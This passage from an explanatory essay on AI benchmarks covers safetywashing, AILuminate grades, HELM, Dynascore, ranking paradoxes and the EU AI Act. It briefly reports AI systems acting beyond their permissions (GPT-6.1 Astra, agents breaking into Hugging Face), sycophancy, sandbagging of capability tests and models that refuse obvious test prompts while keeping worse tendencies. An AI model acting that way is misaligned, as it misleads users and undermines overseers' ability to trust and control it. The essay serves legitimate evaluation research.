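| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with people's preferences | 78.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with people's preferences | 62.1 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions | 33.2 |
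| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely tracked general capability. Both "alignment" tests in the table did, as expected, since people prefer answers from more capable models. Scores on tests of moral knowledge also rose with capability, but a model can correctly identify flattery as wrong and still flatter people. More capable models did worse on two of the tests of behavior, MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy.

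The negative result for WMDP is less surprising, because a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology too. It shows that greater ability brings a danger with it, which most people would have suspected already.

Ren and colleagues give an example of safetywashing involving BBQ, a bias benchmark. Some of its questions don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that names a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Others include the missing information and serve as a control. Scores on the control questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, because these questions mainly test reading. Google DeepMind used them to measure safety, though BBQ's makers had not intended them for that.

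A technical choice can have the same effect. The Brier score is a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and lower is better. In a simplified form,

Brier score = (accuracy − stated confidence)² + accuracy · (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence scores 0.21, while one that is right 95% of the time but always states 80% confidence scores about 0.07. The second model gets the better (lower) score because it is more accurate, although its confidence is off by 15 percentage points. Across the chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. A measure that used only the calibration part had a correlation of 20.1%, so it would reward work on calibration much better.

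### When a capable model is a safer model

A gain in safety can be real even if it comes from greater capability. If a model stops recommending dangerous doses because it knows more medicine, patients are safer, whatever its developers intended. Ren and colleagues largely accept this, and conclude that safety researchers should leave such problems to the rest of the field and work on those that remain as models grow. Their online summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, takes its title from an essay on how methods that use ever more computing power tend to overtake clever ones.

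This is sensible advice for someone deciding which research to fund, but it is less useful to a hospital choosing between two models. The hospital should care how often each model gives a dangerous answer, not why. Ren and colleagues recommend that companies claim better safety only if safety has improved more than capability. A company could instead report the improvement and say that it came with a more capable model. That would be accurate as long as nobody took it to mean that the model had become safer in every way, since a model that knows more about safe doses may also know more about poisons.

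A commenter on the online summary objected that more capable models also tend to be newer, so their developers may have done more safety work on them. That work could produce the correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show a cause and might not hold for other models, but defended them as a starting point for deciding what to work on.

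Success is also hard to identify with this measure. If every developer adopted a good defence against harmful requests and kept improving it, newer models would be both more capable and safer. The correlation would rise, and the benchmark would start to look like another test of capability. Ren and colleagues would welcome this, since they want training methods that tie safety to capability. But a high correlation could then mean either that safety researchers have added nothing or that their methods have become standard.

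The lower figures in the table are uncertain too. With 26 models, a correlation has a standard error of about 20 percentage points if there is no real relationship, so the results for Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs and Human Jailbreaks could be due to chance. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would produce one too. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the results can't show which safety tests correlate with capability today. The online summary notes that TruthfulQA had been less correlated with scale among weaker models and predicts that the correlation for sycophancy will also rise.

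### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, is a more recent attempt at a common safety test. According to Stanford HAI, it tests systems with prompts that could lead to dangerous, illegal or undesirable replies in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime and child exploitation. Each system gets one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent".

The main test imitates normal use and covers some systems with external safety filters and some without. With filters, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large received a grade of "Very Good". The smaller models Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE and Phi 4 received the same grade without filters. Stanford HAI warns against comparing the two groups because the conditions differed.

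A second test repeats the exercise with prompts designed to get around the systems' safeguards. Nearly every system did worse, and some fell by a full grade or more. This test is still a trial, and MLCommons identified the systems by number instead of name in the published results. Customers therefore can't use the results to choose a system, and developers gain no publicity from doing well.

Grades have an advantage over ranks here because several systems can be "Very Good" at once, and no system wins by a tenth of a point. This matters when scores are close together, as they are on HELM Safety, an older collection of safety tests that reports average scores. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on it, and Stanford HAI suspects that the tests are becoming saturated. But grades also give a developer less reason to improve a system that is well within its grade.

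AILuminate covers only part of safety. A model could resist every AILuminate prompt by refusing all requests, which is why HELM Safety also tests the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. AILuminate also mainly tests how a system replies to people, but an agent could refuse every bad request and still exceed its permissions during ordinary work.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the system cards

Events in 2026 make it harder to argue that developers ignore alignment. Leading companies now publish long system cards with new models, describing the tests they ran before release. These often include alignment tests, such as whether a model deceives its users. The cards sometimes report unfavorable findings. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, though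 it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

OpenAI went further in September, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model sometimes did things in internal tests that it had no permission to do.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, whereas the testers of GPT-6.1 Astra had results they could cite. The comparison supports Hendrycks's view that people take a problem more seriously once they can measure it, although two decisions by one company are not much evidence.

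Public rankings probably had little to do with OpenAI's decision. The main leaderboards don't score whether an agent stays within its permissions, and a company can't win customers with a high rank for a model it doesn't release. OpenAI gave up a chance to improve its position, but waiting may have hurt it less than it would have hurt a rival, because GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, led several benchmarks. OpenAI also had reason to be careful because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another incident could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers, however well the model scored.

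Company safety rules may explain such decisions better than a change in what leaderboards reward. A leaderboard compares a model with its rivals, while a safety framework sets a limit that applies even to the best model on the market. However, the company usually writes that limit itself and can relax it. System cards have a similar weakness, because each developer chooses its own tests and readers can seldom compare results across companies. If these rules and tests did influence OpenAI, they did so without a public ranking.

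## Alternatives to the single ranking

The most direct way to make a ranking account for fairness or reliability is to measure them as well. Researchers have done this and have also proposed letting users weigh the results, setting minimum standards, or publishing scores without naming a winner. Some of these ideas are several years old, so there is some evidence of how they work in practice.

### Seven measures side by side

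In November 2022, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a test of 30 language models from 12 organisations. The paper first listed what people might use a model for and what they might want from it, then selected which parts of the list to test. It aimed to measure accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency on each of 16 core tasks, such as answering questions or summarising news, and covered 98 of the 112 combinations of task and measure.

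HELM also gave every model the same tests. Before that, researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, and the papers that introduced Google's T5 and one of Anthropic's models had no datasets in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0%. The tests cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and took about 19,500 GPU hours for the others.

The extra measures were partly redundant, because accurate models also tended to be robust and fair. This was partly due to the definitions. Robustness was accuracy after changes such as typing errors, and fairness was accuracy after changes such as a switch of dialect, with the worst result counted in both cases. But an accuracy ranking would have hidden some exceptions. TNLG v2, a large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate on questions about stories, with 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the researchers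 altered the text. Calibration was even harder to predict from accuracy. More accurate models were worse calibrated on one common-sense test and better calibrated on a science test.

None of HELM's seven measures covers interpretability, and its later editions concentrated on capability. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a "lightweight" test of general capabilities. *HELM Capabilities* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) has the same focus and refers readers to separate leaderboards for areas such as safety. *HELM Arabic* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) summarises each model's results with one mean score. The HELM software can still measure efficiency, bias and toxicity, but the original plan was to measure them on the same tasks as accuracy, so that nobody could treat them as an afterthought.

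The Stanford team had intended HELM to be a "living" benchmark that it would keep updating. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* now confirms that the project has been scaled down and says the maintainers don't have time to support research collaborations. A wiki article, systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, dates the change to 1 June 2026, though a wiki is a weak source for the date, and reports that CRFM plans no new evaluations for the official leaderboards. Each year, a university centre has to find the people and money to test every new model on many qualities.

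### Letting users set the weights

A reader with seven columns still has to decide how much each one matters. Dynascore, a formula from Facebook AI and Stanford, leaves that choice to the user but does the arithmetic. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, ran submitted models on their own servers and measured accuracy, speed, memory, fairness and robustness. Nobody can add gigabytes to percentages, so they first worked out a price for each quality in points of accuracy. They sorted the models from most to least accurate and compared each model xᵢ with the next one down:

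rate(M) = average of |M(xᵢ) − M(xᵢ₊₁)| / |accuracy(xᵢ) − accuracy(xᵢ₊₁)|

Here M is the other quality, such as gigabytes of memory saved. The score is then

Dynascore(x) = Σ w_M · M(x) / rate(M)

where the sum includes accuracy itself, at a rate of 1. By default, accuracy has half the weight and the other four qualities have an eighth each. These are some of the results for judging whether a text is positive or negative:

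| Model | Accuracy (%) | Memory (GB) | Fairness (%) | Dynascore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.1 | 4.8 | 94.1 | 71.3 |
| RoBERTa | 73.7 | 4.1 | 93.9 | 70.1 |
| T5 | 73.2 | 9.1 | 93.4 | 69.3 |
| Always gives the commonest answer | 35.9 | 1.1 | 100.0 | 57.9 |
| FastText | 53.3 | 1.7 | 78.5 | 57.4 |

The full results for this task imply a rate of about 2.4 gigabytes per point of accuracy. Much of that comes from one pair of models, RoBERTa and T5, which were half a point apart in accuracy and almost 5 gigabytes apart in memory. Without T5, the rate would be about 0.7 gigabytes per point, and each gigabyte would count three and a half times as much towards every other model's score. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores shift as models are added, and they meant the default exchange rates only as a starting point.

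The fourth row shows a program that ignores the text and gives the same answer every time. It ranked above FastText, a small, fast model that was right much more often. To measure fairness, Ma and colleagues changed names and pronouns, for example from "James" to "Jamal", and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. A program that ignores its input always passes this test. They knew that their measure was crude and worried that it could support false claims of fairness, but they preferred a flawed measure to none.

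The weights matter mainly to users who change them. With the default weights, the ranking was nearly the same as a ranking by accuracy. The most accurate model came first on all four of the site's tasks, and only two pairs of adjacent models swapped places among the 29 entries. When the researchers gave more weight to speed and memory, FastText rose from last place to third on the task in the table, overtaking T5.

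Other researchers have tried the formula. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) used it to recalculate two leaderboards for search systems, but as a demonstration, not as a ranking the leaderboards had adopted. Ma and colleagues tested only existing models, so their results can't show whether anybody would build a smaller or fairer model to get a better Dynascore.

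### How a third model can reverse the order of two others

Prices are not the only reason why a new entry can disturb the rest of a table. HELM ranked models by mean win rate, the share of its rivals that a model beats, averaged over all tasks. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five. Then somebody adds model C, which comes last on those three tasks and between B and A on the other two:

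| Model | Place on tasks 1–3 | Place on tasks 4–5 | Rivals beaten before C joins | Rivals beaten after C joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 60% | 60% |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 40% | 70% |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | – | 20% |

B now beats one of its two rivals on the first three tasks and both on the other two, so its average win rate is (3 · 50% + 2 · 100%) / 5 = 70%. B takes first place although neither A nor B has changed. C is worse than B on every task, so it could be a weaker version of B. A company could in principle move its model ahead of a competitor's by also submitting a weaker version of its own.

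A cleverer rule can't remove every problem of this kind. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections that Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. If there are at least three tasks and three models, no rule that uses only the order of the models on each task can meet all of these conditions:

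- It gives a consistent ranking whatever the orders on the separate tasks are.
- If A beats B on every task, A ranks above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how those two compare on each task, not on any other model.
- No single task always decides the result.

Win rates break the third condition. Majority voting on each pair of models meets it but can break the first, as Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show with HELM's results on formal logic questions. They treat three measures as the voters:

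| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so these comparisons form a cycle with no winner. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU. They searched through many combinations of measures to find them, so 51 out of 57 is not the chance that a published ranking contains one. They also averaged the models' ranks, which is equivalent to using win rates, and found reversals in 44 subjects, where adding one model changed the order of others. On world history, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking,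 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of results, but real results are more orderly. If models can be lined up from small and fast to large and accurate so that each measure's scores peak at one model and fall with distance from it on either side, majority voting produces a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures and found such a line for every MMLU subject in 1,426 of them (41%). An organiser can check for such a line before deciding how to rank.

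### Averages and the choice of tasks

Averaging the scores themselves avoids the reversal, because C's results don't enter into A's or B's average, but it gives more weight to tasks with widely spread scores. Suppose A leads B by 1 point on each of four tasks, and B leads A by 10 points on a fifth. B's average is 1.2 points higher. If someone replaces 70% of the official answers on the fifth task with random ones, B's expected lead there shrinks to 3 points, and A's average becomes 0.2 points higher, even though A and B are still in the same order on every task.

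Zhang and Hardt used this kind of interference to measure how stable a ranking is. A program looked for the amounts of noise that would disturb the ranking most. They compared the result with how much the tasks disagreed about the order of the models, on a scale from 0 (the same order on all tasks) to 1 (unrelated orders):

| Benchmark | Disagreement between tasks | Largest move by one model (% of the table) |
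|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 86 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 72 |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 33 |

Across the benchmarks that average scores, disagreement correlated at 0.96 with overall reshuffling and at 0.77 with the largest single move. For rankings by win rate, where the researchers added weaker models instead of noise, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. These are worst cases, and in some of them hardly any correct answers remain. But even with at least half of each task's answers left intact, one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard moved by 45% of the length of the ranking.

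Tasks that all test the same thing produce a stable ranking but add little information. Fairness, cost and accuracy are worth measuring separately because they can disagree, but the more they disagree, the more a ranking that combines them depends on details unrelated to the models' quality.

The choice of tasks can change which model wins, even when nobody is trying to influence the result. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked about 55 models on SuperGLUE using every possible set of four of its eight tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes. On Long Range Arena, a test of how models handle long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks listed in the paper.

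"Lottery" is a slightly strong word for this, because only six of the 55 models ever won, whichever tasks counted, and the leaders may have been so close that any small change would reorder them. A model that does well on every task without being the best at any may also be what a customer needs. Dehghani and colleagues object that averaging assumes every customer wants such a model, when some need a model for one job.

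The type of average also affects the ranking. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) replaced SuperGLUE's ordinary average with the geometric mean, which lowers the overall score more when a system does very badly on one task. The human baseline moved from third place to first, so whether any system appeared to outperform humans depended on the choice of average.

Rankings by win rate are typically the hardest to manipulate, which partly makes up for the reversals. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) finds this for a developer who raises a model's scores on a few chosen tasks. A huge gain on one task can at most make the model beat every rival on that task, so the developer has to improve on more tasks. Models already near the top can still gain places with a few well-chosen improvements.

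### Minimum standards before ranking

In any weighted total, high accuracy can make up for poor fairness. An organiser can prevent this by setting a threshold for one quality, excluding every model that doesn't meet it, and ranking the rest by another quality. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* suggests either capping the cost and ranking by accuracy, or requiring a minimum accuracy, such as an earlier year's best score, and ranking by cost. An accuracy requirement would have kept the program that always gives the same answer out of Dynaboard's table.

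The two models in the fairness example scored 96.1% and 96.0% on average but 60% and 96% on the smaller group. If the organiser requires 90% in every group, the first model is excluded and the second wins. Under this rule, a new entry can't reverse the order of two others, because each model passes or fails regardless of the other entries and a single score ranks those that pass.

A threshold can exclude a model that narrowly meets it. Suppose the minimum is 90% and a model's true accuracy on the smaller group is 91%. On a test with 500 cases from that group, the model has roughly a one in five chance of scoring below 90% and losing its place. Developers also have no reason to improve a quality beyond the minimum, a problem shared by the grades that some safety benchmarks use. And the organiser must decide which groups to check and how strict to be, which an average leaves vague.

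Some competitions have limited the computing resources a model can use. Ma and colleagues mention EfficientQA, a question-answering contest, as an example, but describe such rules as rare. These limits are easy to apply because an organiser can measure a model's size exactly, in an agreed unit. Penalties for wrong answers are milder, since they lower a model's score but don't exclude it.

### Publishing results without a winner

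Wang and colleagues, who want to abolish fairness leaderboards, accept that leaderboards have been fundamental to research progress and that something has to replace them. They would count a new method as progress if it let developers control a trade-off they couldn't control before. In one of their examples, a model that helps select students for scholarships might either ignore applicants' race or take it into account. A suite of separate tests would show the difference, and the better choice would depend on the purpose of the scholarship and on the law. Researchers working on something else could run the same suite to check for side effects, which reviewers could consider when judging their papers.

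Their proposal still allows experts who know a particular use well to produce a ranking for it, provided they state which values they put first. Wang and colleagues oppose a general ranking with a list of caveats, because people tend to remember the ranking and forget the caveats. They are also wary of some charts that compare several qualities at once, since the order of the axes can change a reader's impression.

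Several collections of fairness tests exist, but Wang and colleagues find them incomplete. For example, the tests that Anthropic reported for Claude 3 examined bias only with multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks unbiased options may still write biased text. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of face classifiers is the best evidence that a comparison can have an effect without a permanent leaderboard. All three audited companies reduced their error gaps afterward. However, the audit still compared named competitors, and the companies may have cared about looking worse than one another.

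Some people object that a benchmark without a winner attracts less effort. Dehghani and colleagues observe that benchmarks with leaderboards tend to catch on early, which encourages dataset makers to set up competitions. They give examples rather than counts, but the objection is plausible because first place is easier to advertise than a profile of strengths and weaknesses. HELM's decline doesn't show whether the objection is right, since HELM did publish rankings. The popularity of interpretability among safety researchers is a partial counterexample.

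A fairness suite would probably get fewer entries than a fairness leaderboard, but the leaderboard's extra entries would come from people trying to raise a particular number. Wang and colleagues point out that counting vulgar words is a useful way to check a model, but if developers optimise for that count, the model may also stop using slurs that the people they once targeted have reclaimed.

### A record behind each score

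An audit trail lets other people check a score by recording the model and dataset versions, the exact prompts, the model's outputs, and how the evaluator graded them. The SWE-bench auditors needed this kind of detail because they couldn't tell from a percentage alone that a test had rejected a correct repair.

Liang and colleagues released all of HELM's prompts and the models' answers from the start, and Stanford CRFM did the same for the Arabic edition. With the answers to each question, a reader can recalculate the result with different weights or look at one group of cases separately. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes making such releases compulsory.

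The datasets need records too. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that the UCI repository's iris dataset had been used for years before researchers discovered that several versions were in circulation. One has a wrong petal length for the 90th flower, and another has wrong measurements for the 35th and 38th. The dataset has only 150 flowers, so each one accounts for two thirds of a percentage point of accuracy, and results from different papers may not be comparable. The paper recommends that repositories assign a new version number whenever a file changes.

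A second case from the same repository is a dataset on bank customers in Germany, whose documentation mixed up or misdescribed the codes for eight variables. For example, the housing code 2 meant that a customer rented, but the documentation listed it as the code for owners. A model's accuracy doesn't depend on what people call the codes, so no leaderboard would have exposed the mistake. Anyone who interpreted the model would have drawn conclusions about home owners from data on tenants. A researcher tracked down the original sources and supplied a corrected version in 2019, 25 years after the dataset appeared.

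Audit trails have drawbacks. If evaluators publish every question with its answer, developers may train models on them, deliberately or not. ARC Prize avoids this by keeping its scoring puzzles private, but then outsiders have to trust its grading. Showing the records only to independent auditors would be a compromise. Even complete records can't show what a company trained its model on, and a ranking based on accuracy still rewards only accuracy, however well it is documented.

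### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

None of these proposals gives a company much reason to care about a quality its customers ignore, but a law can. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, list the places where the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks. They expect benchmarks to inform the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems (Article 15(2)), which include some used in areas such as hiring and credit. Benchmarks will also help decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" (Article 51(1) and Annex XIII), and early drafts of the Act's Code of Practice named them as a way for the makers of such models to assess risks.

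A legal requirement works like a minimum threshold, but the penalty for failing it is more serious than being left off a leaderboard. A company can't make up for poor robustness by ranking first in accuracy, and it has to meet the requirement even if no competitor does.

Leaderboards encourage companies to exaggerate what their models can do, but the classification of general-purpose models could encourage some to understate it. The makers of a model with systemic risk have extra duties, so a company that wants to avoid them could benefit from a lower score on capability tests. Regulators would then have to watch for sandbagging as well as inflated scores.

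*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) argues that there is a fundamental mismatch between what existing benchmarks measure and what the EU AI Act requires. The Code of Practice covers abilities such as carrying out AI research without help, and tendencies such as colluding with other AI systems against people's interests, whereas most benchmarks test performance on specific tasks. *Bench-2-CoP* adds that training can teach a model to refuse obvious test requests while worse tendencies remain, so a fixed set of questions can't replace experts who try to make the model misbehave.
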